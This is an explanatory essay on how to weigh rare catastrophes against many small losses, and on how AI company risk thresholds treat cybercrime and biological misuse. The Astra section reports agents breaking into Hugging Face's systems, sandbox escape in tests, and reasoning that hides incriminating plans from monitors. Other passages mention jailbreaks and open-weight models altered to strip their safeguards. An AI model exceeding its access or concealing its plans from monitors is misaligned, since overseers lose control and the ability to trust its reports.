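Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which three problems each cause 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

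A catastrophe could plausibly cause a wider collapse, but this doesn't require a special rule for catastrophes, because the extra deaths belong in the expected toll like any others. If a disaster that killed 500 million people had a 10% chance of causing a collapse that killed another billion, its expected toll would be 600 million.

The argument also works only for disasters large enough to threaten collapse. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. Societies survived COVID-19, which killed roughly 15 million people. European society survived the Black Death, which killed more than a quarter of Europe's population, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). The same paper reports that the Massachusett lost 86% of their population after contact with European diseases, and the Western Abenaki 98%. The threshold for collapse is therefore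 probably far above a million deaths, though modern economies may be more fragile than medieval ones because they depend on each other for food and fuel.

People often add that catastrophes are irreversible. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. A death in a car crash is as permanent as a death in an epidemic. He suggests two more useful meanings. The first concerns the value of keeping options open. A government that delays a dam can still build it later, but it can't restore a flooded valley. The second is the loss of something unique. Neither depends only on the death toll. For example, 10,000 deaths a year could destroy a unique culture if they all fell on one small people.

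### Risk aversion over large losses

Economists usually explain risk aversion by the declining value of each extra dollar. Suppose a person's welfare is the logarithm of their income. A 1-in-900 chance of losing 90% of that income has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 0.1%, but lowers expected welfare about 2.6 times as much. A 1-in-10 chance of losing 1% is only about half a percent worse than the certain loss. Risk aversion therefore adds a lot of weight to a loss of most of someone's income, but hardly any to a small loss. A $1 trillion disaster is about 1% of world output, so if everyone shared the loss in proportion to income, risk aversion would give it almost no extra weight.

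Some researchers apply a similar formula to deaths, in which the badness of *d* deaths is *d*^γ. In the opening example, this makes the rare disaster 100^(γ − 1) times as bad as the steady loss. If γ is 1.2, it is 2.5 times as bad. If γ is 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from people's choices about road accidents, it is about half as bad. We can't infer how to weigh a million deaths from a study of accidents that kill a few people, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that γ is above 1.

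It is also hard to see why γ should be above 1. The millionth victim of an epidemic doesn't lose more than the first, whereas the last dollar a person loses matters more than the first because they have less left. Any extra harm from an epidemic's size has to fall on someone, presumably the survivors, and an analyst can count it directly.

Sometimes it is even better for people to die together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of dying is one in four however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, they nearly eliminate the chance that some will have to mourn the others. The American president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Schelling's point applies much less to an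 epidemic, because a million deaths would still leave many millions of bereaved relatives.

Surveys don't show that the public wants regulators to be catastrophe averse. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's table, 13 favour accepting catastrophes, three favour avoiding them and three are mixed. For example, in a survey of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought separate accidents would be worse.

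These answers deserve limited weight. Most of the studies used scenarios with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and wording can reverse the result. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% of people preferred to save 200 of 600 people for certain rather than gamble on saving all of them. When the researchers described the same options as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. People may also fail to grasp how much worse 100,000 deaths are than 1,000, which would make them too willing to accept catastrophes.

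### Can society spread small losses more easily?

Suppose a million households each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them can expect to pay about $100 million, and in about 95% of years the bill will be within 2% of that. It can cover its claims with premiums only slightly above $100 per household.

Now suppose a single disaster hits all the households at once, with a 1% chance each year. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 3% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to collect another $300 million a year in premiums, which raises each household's premium to about $400. This added cost is a good reason to pay more than the average loss to prevent concentrated losses. Insurers face the same problem when one large cyber attack could hit thousands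 of the companies they cover.

This reason is much stronger for money than for lives, because no payment compensates the dead. A government can also borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades, so it may not need to hold a reserve. And many frequent losses are not spread. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer and has no insurance bears the whole loss herself, even though it would be tiny if shared among a million people.

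People may even mind a loss less when others suffer it too. Rheinberger and Treich cite an experiment in which people were willing to pay more to insure against independent losses than against losses that hit everyone together.

### Future generations

If humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, about as long as our relative *Homo erectus* lasted, extinction would eliminate 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use this figure, rounded to 10^16, to compare the cost-effectiveness of preventing different kinds of biological disaster. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% for a century. The cost per year of life saved is then $250 billion divided by the expected number of years saved.

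| Basis for the chance of extinction | Estimated chance | Cost per year of life saved | Same, with future costs and benefits discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% by 2100 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pandemic risk from research × 1 in 10,000 | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million per year | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Extrapolation from past wars and terrorism | 0.5 to 1.4 in a million per year | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

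By comparison, they estimate that preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life saved. Without discounting, preventing extinction is at least 100 times cheaper. With a 5% discount rate, it costs less than the $100,000 per year of life that rich countries typically consider reasonable in healthcare only if the survey's probabilities are used.

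The argument can change the comparison even for a much smaller disaster. Suppose each epidemic in the opening example also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to extinction. The yearly chance of extinction is one in a million, which adds 8,000 expected deaths a year among people alive today and nearly doubles the average toll. If future generations count too, the extra expected loss is 16 billion years of life a year, compared with about 500,000 for the original 10,000 deaths, at 50 years each.

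Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that most detailed philosophical work gives future people the same value as people alive now. But someone can agree that people born in the year 3000 will matter as much as we do and still not think it a loss if they are never born. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to the people who die, and most of the 1.6 × 10^16 years are not counted.

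### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the average. Suppose 100 epidemics have the following death tolls.

| Deaths in each epidemic | Number of epidemics | Total deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 900,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 9 | 9 million | 8.2% |
| 100 million | 1 | 100 million | 91% |

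The mean is about 1.1 million deaths, but it would be 100,000 without the largest epidemic. A historian whose records covered a random half of these epidemics would have a 50% chance of missing the largest one, and in that case would underestimate the mean by a factor of about 11.

The table follows the pattern of a power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^α

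where *m* is the smallest size counted. With α = 0.5, an event 100 times as large is 10 times as rare, so each row of the table contributes 10 times as many deaths as the row above. If the rows went on forever, the mean would be infinite. With α = 1.5, an event 100 times as large would be 1,000 times as rare, each row would contribute a tenth as much as the one above, and the mean would be finite. The dividing line is α = 1.

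*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The deadliest epidemic killed about 137.5 million people, roughly 39% of the total.

They estimate an α of about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite. The true mean must be finite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. So they stretch the scale of death tolls until the world's population corresponds to infinity, fit the power law on that scale, and convert the result back. This gives a mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, about 40% more than the simple average, because it accounts for epidemics larger than any on record.

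In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even though its death toll doesn't. If cases double every week, one case becomes about 1,000 after 10 weeks, a million after 20 and a billion after 30. Ordinary variation in how long growth lasts therefore produces enormous variation in the death toll.

Whether epidemics follow a power law is less certain. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) and its longer successor, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), report that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same data at least as well. One of Cirillo and Taleb's tests divides the deadliest event by the total for all events. If the mean is finite, this ratio shrinks towards zero as more events are added, but for a lognormal distribution like this one it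 shrinks so slowly that 72 events are too few to show whether the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb's margin of error also includes values of α above 1.

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that policymakers shouldn't compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents. This is good advice when both averages come from past records, because the record of epidemics probably leaves out the largest events. But their argument doesn't show that two threats with the same true average deserve different treatment. In the opening example, the 1% chance and the million deaths are given, so the average doesn't leave out any larger events.

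### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty itself can create a heavy tail. A bell curve has a thin tail if we know how wide it is. If we have to estimate its width from limited data, we need to allow for a much wider curve. Averaging over the possible widths gives extreme outcomes far more probability than any single bell curve would.

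His dismal theorem also assumes a form of risk aversion in which the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Suppose each step up in severity is 10 times as bad. If each step is also 20 times less likely, the steps contribute 1, ½, ¼ and so on to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds 2. If each step is only five times less likely, they contribute 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total has no limit. Cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, because any reduction in the risk, however small, seems to be worth any price.

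Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many realistic cases don't meet. Much of the debate concerns the assumption of unlimited losses. This assumption fits badly with how people behave, since someone who considered their own death infinitely bad would never cross a road to buy a newspaper. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued even human extinction at a finite $336 quadrillion, by counting 12 billion lives at $28 million each.

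If losses are capped, the expected loss is finite, but it may depend heavily on the size of the cap. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that ordinary utility calculations also limit what society should sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, in proportion to its probability. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything, society should give up at most 0.1% of its welfare. Ayres and Sandilya treat this limit as a weakness of the method, but it seems better than a formula that would justify giving up everything. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about the technicalities. Those ideas hold despite Nordhaus's criticism, because ignorance about the worst outcomes can raise the expected loss a great deal without making it infinite.

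### Equal concern for each victim

If the victims in the opening example are a random sample of eight billion people, each person has the same yearly chance of dying from either threat, about 1.25 in a million. A regulator who makes the rare disaster count 2.5 times as much would choose to prevent 5,000 expected deaths from it rather than 10,000 routine deaths, and the people who died as a result could fairly object that their lives counted for less.

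Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, found a more general conflict between catastrophe aversion and fairness in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose a town of 100 people must either expose one resident to certain death or give everyone an independent 1% chance of dying. Both options cause one expected death. Sharing the risk seems fairer, but it has a 26% chance of killing two or more people, while the first option always kills exactly one. A strictly catastrophe-averse planner would therefore have to choose the unfair option. Keeney proved that anyone who consistently prefers to share risks equally must accept a wider spread in the number of deaths.

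Rheinberger and Treich point out that his proof assumes people's risks are independent, so it applies poorly to epidemics, where one person's infection raises everyone else's risk. The proof also concerns fairness before anyone knows who will die, which Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish from fairness in the eventual outcome. Someone who cares mainly about fairness in the outcome might prefer that everyone share the same fate, which again favours accepting catastrophes.

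Some European regulators build catastrophe aversion into their limits on industrial accidents. A neutral limit requires accidents with at least 10 times as many deaths to be 10 times as rare, while a catastrophe-averse limit might require them to be 100 times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich criticise catastrophe-averse limits for having little theoretical basis.

### Tiny probabilities

Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply the yearly chance of a pandemic by a 1-in-10,000 chance that it ends in extinction or permanent collapse, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". With 1.6 × 10^16 years of life at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of extinction means an expected loss of 16,000 years of life a year, equal to 320 ordinary deaths. An advocate could invent a probability that small for almost any danger and use it to justify almost any expense.

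Guesses about tiny probabilities can also support opposite conclusions. A restriction might reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, or increase it by a similar amount if it delayed a useful medicine. Nobody can tell which effect is larger. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because someone could divide a 1% risk into 10,000 scenarios of one in a million each and then ignore every one.

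Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that uncertainty is not reassuring, because an estimate of a very low risk could be wrong. That is true, but it supports research more than it supports large spending, and they recommend more research before anyone commits large sums. The objection to being swayed by tiny probabilities also doesn't apply to a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths. People insure their houses against less likely losses, and this is generally considered sensible.

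### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay precautions because the costs come now and the benefits much later. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities at all, which makes it hard to calculate an expected loss.

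The first two reasons are about applying expected harm properly, so they don't justify making a catastrophe count for more than its average yearly loss. Voters who ignore a threat that kills an average of 10,000 people a year should take it as seriously as one that kills 10,000 every year, but not more seriously. The third reason goes further, because when probabilities are unknown, choosing the option with the least bad worst case is a reasonable way to avoid disaster without inventing probabilities.

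But complete ignorance is rare. Even a range as wide as 0.01% to 1% a year is useful information, and focusing only on the worst case ignores it. Precautions can also carry their own risk of catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of geo-engineering, a proposed remedy for climate change. If both acting and not acting could end in disaster, a rule to guard against the worst case isn't enough to choose between them, and someone has to judge which disaster is more likely.

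## How do company policies and laws weigh many small losses against one disaster?

Most numerical thresholds give one disaster much more weight than the same harm spread over many small losses. An epidemic attack that killed 10,000 people would easily exceed OpenAI's thresholds. Losses from ordinary online fraud exceed them only when added together, but then a very small AI-driven increase is enough. In practice, developers mostly base their decisions on what a model can do, so these calculations matter less than they seem to.

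### What the thresholds count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches "hundreds of billions of dollars". The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but gave no number for deaths or injuries, referring only to "many individuals".

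OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions, and two of them make it hard for ordinary cybercrime to qualify. The harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel it at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from unfolding. An epidemic takes months to spread but presumably qualifies because it is so hard to stop. A year of extra fraud also builds up slowly, but banks and police can respond along the way. Calling the fraud instantaneous because each victim feels the loss at once seems a strained reading of a condition about severe harm.

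A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), sets a far lower threshold. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". OpenAI gives this as one example of severe harm, so the definition could include other cases.

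According to Lukosiute and colleagues, xAI's August 2025 framework and SB 53 also use $1 billion. Anthropic's original 2023 policy referred to a level similar to OpenAI's, but by 2025 Anthropic had stopped giving a number. The EU code lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't require a single catastrophic event, so it could cover a large rise in smaller attacks. It probably wouldn't cover a romance scam, though, because that isn't a sophisticated cyber-attack, and fraud accounts for most of the reported losses.

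### Why the counting rule decides the matter

Victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025. That total is close to the $1 billion threshold, but the average loss was about $40,000, and it would take about 25,000 losses of that size to reach $1 billion.

The table applies both ways of counting to cybercrime, using the estimate that it costs the world $500 billion a year.

| Threshold | Single incident | Added up over a year |
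|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | A few past attacks were large enough, such as NotPetya and WannaCry | AI passes if it raises costs by 0.2% |
| $100 billion | No recorded attack was large enough | AI passes if it raises costs by 20% |

The middle column leaves out nearly all the cost of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues call this a possible blind spot, because a model could add more than $100 billion of harm a year without contributing to any event that a single-incident policy covers.

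It also isn't always clear what counts as a single incident under OpenAI's definition. In the MOVEit attack of 2023, criminals harmed many organisations by exploiting one file-transfer program, which looks like one incident. The count is less clear if a gang uses one AI system to run the same investment scam on 100,000 people, who lose $10,000 each, or $1 billion in total. A prosecutor might call that a single scheme, while a company's lawyer might count 100,000 incidents.

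The thresholds also imply a higher value per death than standard policy analysis uses. Treating 50 deaths and $1 billion as equally serious implies $20 million per death, more than twice Righetti's $8.75 million. In the Preparedness Framework, if "thousands" starts at 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the implied value is $100 million per death, or about 11 times Righetti's. At Righetti's value per death, a cyber attack that causes only financial losses must therefore do about 11 times as much harm as an epidemic to count as severe under that framework.

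This is defensible because companies can recover from financial losses, while deaths are permanent. But it is a value judgement, and OpenAI's only explanation is that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention.

A threshold based on the size of an incident can also leave out how likely the incident is. Suppose one model adds $50 billion of fraud every year, in small amounts. Another adds a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year, an expected loss valued at less than $1 million. A threshold based only on the size of a single incident would cover the second model but not the first, although the first causes more than 50,000 times as much expected harm.

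Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, criticised AI companies for focusing on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paying too little attention to how likely that harm was. OpenAI has since moved some way towards their position, and now says it estimates both the severity and the probability of biological and cyber harm under its legal framework. That framework covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. It sets no numerical threshold for either word, so it is unclear whether it covers the 1-in-100,000 model.

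### Is a 0.2% rise too low a bar?

The required rise depends on the baseline, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. The table uses the central estimate and both ends of the 90% interval.

| Yearly cost of cybercrime | Rise that adds $1 billion | Rise that adds $10 billion | Rise that adds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

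Lukosiute and colleagues use $100 billion to represent OpenAI's threshold, which is a 20% rise on the central estimate. They regard this as a fairly modest increase that criminals could achieve just by working more efficiently. It would still be a very large change in crime worldwide, and the evidence on AI-related fraud is too weak to show whether it has happened. "Hundreds of billions" more naturally means at least $200 billion, which would take a 40% rise.

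A threshold of $1 billion in total yearly losses, or about 12 cents per person worldwide, is much too low to trigger strict measures. Any tool that helps people write emails or software probably helps criminals cause that much loss, so nearly every useful model would exceed the threshold, and it would no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Nobody could check whether a model had exceeded it either, because the error in estimates of total losses is hundreds of times larger than $1 billion.

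A small percentage increase can hide a large harm. A developer who reports that a model raises cybercrime by 2% is reporting $10 billion of harm a year. A single attack that did that much harm would be on the scale of NotPetya and would lead the news for weeks. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

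So a $1 billion threshold makes some sense for a single incident but very little for a yearly total. If regulators want to count cumulative losses, they need a separate, higher threshold, and they have to settle several questions that a single-incident rule lets them avoid.

How strict a loss threshold is depends on the period over which losses are counted. A $10 billion threshold is ten times as strict over ten years as over one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but they note that a biological weapon could take several years to develop, so harm from it could fall outside that period.

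Regulators also have to decide whether to count companies' contributions separately or together. Suppose five companies' models each raise cybercrime by 0.15%. Each adds $750 million and stays below $1 billion, but together they add $3.75 billion. If every company also uses a baseline that assumes criminals could use a competitor's model instead, each can claim that its own model adds nothing. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

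Companies and lawmakers also have to decide whether to subtract what a model saves defenders from the losses it causes. Ignoring those savings could make cybercrime worse by restricting a model that prevents more losses than it causes. But if the savings count, developers could offset measurable harm with benefits they estimated themselves.

### How other industries limit risk

Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other dangerous industries. Regulators in these industries often set both an individual limit, which caps one person's yearly chance of dying, and a societal limit, which caps the chance that a single event kills many people.

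The individual limit covers cumulative harm. If one worker died each month in a separate accident at a factory with 1,000 workers, the factory would never breach a limit on large accidents, but each worker would have a 1.2% chance of dying every year, which no regulator would accept. AI policies that count only single incidents have something like the societal limit but no individual limit.

Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Applied to everyone in the world, that would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's main AI scenario adds 12,000, which is over the limit, while his reviewers' estimate of 6,000 is under it. Both estimates come from medians, and the means are several times higher. At $8.75 million per death, 8,000 deaths are valued at $70 billion, equivalent to a 14% rise in the cost of cybercrime. At the OECD's world average of $2.7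 million, they are valued at about $22 billion, equivalent to a 4% rise.

This is a rough calculation, because regulators designed the limit for people living near a power station, not for a technology that billions of people use. But it treats both threats alike and puts a reasonable limit for cybercrime well above $1 billion and somewhat below $100 billion. Koessler and colleagues consider such consistency a main advantage of risk thresholds. If regulators express cyber and biological risk in the same unit, they can hold both to the same standard.

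Limits on single events vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million down to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are also deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator uses the formula

P = 10⁻⁵ / *N*²

for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people. Ten deaths may then have a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and 1,000 deaths only 1 in a billion. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the expected deaths allowed fall by nine-tenths. Extended to an epidemic with 10,000 deaths, the formula gives 1 in 100 billion a year, and it is hard to see how anyone who works with dangerous pathogens could prove that they meet it.

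British nuclear regulators use two levels of risk, which would suit cybercrime better than one. Risk above the upper level is unacceptable, whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For cybercrime, an AI developer could have to take every reasonable precaution if a release were expected to increase losses by a few billion dollars a year, and the release would be blocked only if the expected increase were near $100 billion.

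Koessler and colleagues don't think risk estimates are reliable enough to decide releases on their own. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easy when the inputs are guesses. Koessler and colleagues want regulators or companies to first set a limit on risk, then identify the capabilities that would push risk above it, and then test models for those capabilities. Crossing the risk limit itself might only require the company to notify its board or run more tests.

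### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's framework already relies on capabilities. It has two levels for each field.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |

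A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified the safeguards.

Under OpenAI's framework, a risk is supposed to be instantaneous or irremediable to qualify. But OpenAI describes the danger at the High level for cybersecurity as a greater volume of existing attacks, which is cumulative harm. In practice, the policy therefore covers some losses that its general conditions seem to exclude.

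The same label can also stand for different expected harm in different fields. OpenAI associates its Critical level with millions of deaths in biology, but for cybersecurity it writes of possible "catastrophe" from attacks on military or industrial systems and gives no figure. Koessler and colleagues warned that companies could end up tolerating different levels of risk in different fields if they set capability thresholds without estimating the risk first.

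OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was developing. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and used two further, previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

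These results are strong evidence of skill, but they don't measure expected loss. OpenAI's announcement contains no estimate of how many attacks Astra would enable or what they would cost, so nothing in it shows that the choice between single and cumulative harm affected the rating.

OpenAI then added several safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more requests, and in OpenAI's tests Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, also describes stricter isolation and encryption inside the company. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which makes monitoring harder.

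According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version of OpenAI's model refuses advanced security work, and a small group of testers got access to those abilities first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits will also block some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It held back a larger training run until 28 August and continued smaller work under tighter controls. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say when it had specified the Critical safeguards, so it's unclear whether these steps satisfied the rule to halt development.

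Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, though the company's September announcements still used the 2025 definition of Critical. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a ban on live internet access when training its most advanced models. OpenAI was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's standards.

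### The restrictions on Claude Fable and Mythos

A government can also restrict a model without using a published harm threshold. According to *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), the US government used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, because a jailbreak had raised concerns about cyber attacks. In this account, Anthropic had to restrict access for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were not US persons.

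This account comes from a forum post written in early July, while details were still emerging, so the motive in particular needs better evidence. If the account is right, fear of hacking led the government to impose a broader restriction than the one OpenAI later chose for Astra, and to do so without a clear and open process.

Ben_N doubts that cyber attacks alone could cause a true catastrophe, but suggests that policymakers might still act on them first because they are easier to demonstrate. A tester can have a model attack a computer, but nobody can safely carry out a biological attack to prove that a model would help.

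## Which harm gives the stronger case for strict AI safeguards?

Biological attack probably gives the stronger case for strict safeguards on AI models, because a biological safeguard can block a larger share of dangerous requests and inconveniences fewer people relative to the harm it prevents. Developers may also get no chance to correct a weak safeguard before a disaster. These reasons don't depend on biological attack causing more harm than cybercrime. But much of this advantage disappears once attackers can download an equally good model. The case for limiting the hacking skills that only the newest closed models have may then be as strong.

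### What a safeguard is worth

Net benefit = AI increment × share of misuse that passes through the guarded model × share blocked − cost to legitimate users

The share that passes through the guarded model should include only misuse that has no equally good alternative.

Suppose AI adds $100 billion of harm a year in each field. That figure is close to Righetti's main AI scenario, and cybercrime losses would have to rise by 20% to add that much. All the other values in the table are invented.

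| | Cybercrime | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI increment, per year | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share of misuse that passes through the guarded model | 40% | 40% |
| Share blocked | 25% | 75% |
| Harm prevented | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost to legitimate users | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Net benefit | $6 billion | $29 billion |

The harms are equal, but the biological safeguard is worth nearly five times as much. Even if AI added $300 billion a year to cybercrime, the cyber safeguard would be worth only $26 billion. A larger harm therefore doesn't by itself justify a stricter safeguard.

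A large enough change in any term can reverse the ranking. The next table shows how much each biological value would have to change, with everything else fixed, for the two safeguards to be worth the same.

| Biological value | In the example | Where the safeguards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| AI increment | $100 billion | $23 billion |
| Share that passes through the guarded model | 40% | 9.3% |
| Share blocked | 75% | 17.5% |
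| Cost to legitimate users | $1 billion | $24 billion |

The share that passes through the guarded model could fall below 9.3% very quickly, because the release of one free model can give every attacker an alternative. The AI increment could also be below $23 billion. At the lower rate of attempted attacks in Righetti's appendix, it is $3.5 billion, and the biological safeguard would be worth only about $50 million a year.

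If free models caught up in both fields, the ranking would stay the same, but both safeguards would lose most of their value. If 5% of misuse in each field went through the guarded model, the biological safeguard would be worth $2.75 billion, and the cyber safeguard would cost $2.75 billion more than the losses it prevented.

### Can attackers use another model?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured how far these models trail the best closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

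Open-weight models that trail closed ones by a few months can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview scored 57%. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, achieved the test's hardest and most serious result, running code of its choice, on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

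The gap between open-weight and closed models may be smaller in biology than in advanced hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) describes a written test of laboratory know-how that OpenAI ran before it released an open-weight model in August 2025. That model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from two Chinese companies did about as well. If that is typical, a strict limit on a closed model would prevent less harm in biology than in advanced hacking. But written tests have been a poor guide to laboratory success, so the newest closed models could have a lead that these tests don't measure.

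If only guarded models have a dangerous skill for the first six months, and every attacker can switch to an open-weight model after that, the share of misuse that passes through guarded models averages 10% over five years. That is close to the point where the ranking in the example reverses. For any given skill, a safeguard on a closed model mostly delays misuse. Defenders can fix a lot of software in six months, but that is little time to build a system for screening DNA orders or detecting outbreaks.

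Not every attacker will be able to switch to open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that running and adapting the largest ones takes expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. The novices who account for much of the added risk in Righetti's model may therefore depend on closed models for longer. But people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so novices might only have to find an altered model rather than alter one themselves.

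Ordinary fraud needs the newest model least of all, so the share of it that depends on a guarded model is probably already small.

### How much can a safeguard block, and at what cost?

Biological safeguards perform well in tests. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of dangerous biological requests that every version with full safeguards refused. An early version rarely refused them without its separate classifiers, so nearly all of its protection came from those classifiers. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request even without them. A fixed set of requests is easier to block than a patient person who keeps changing approach, so the share blocked in real use is surely below 100%.

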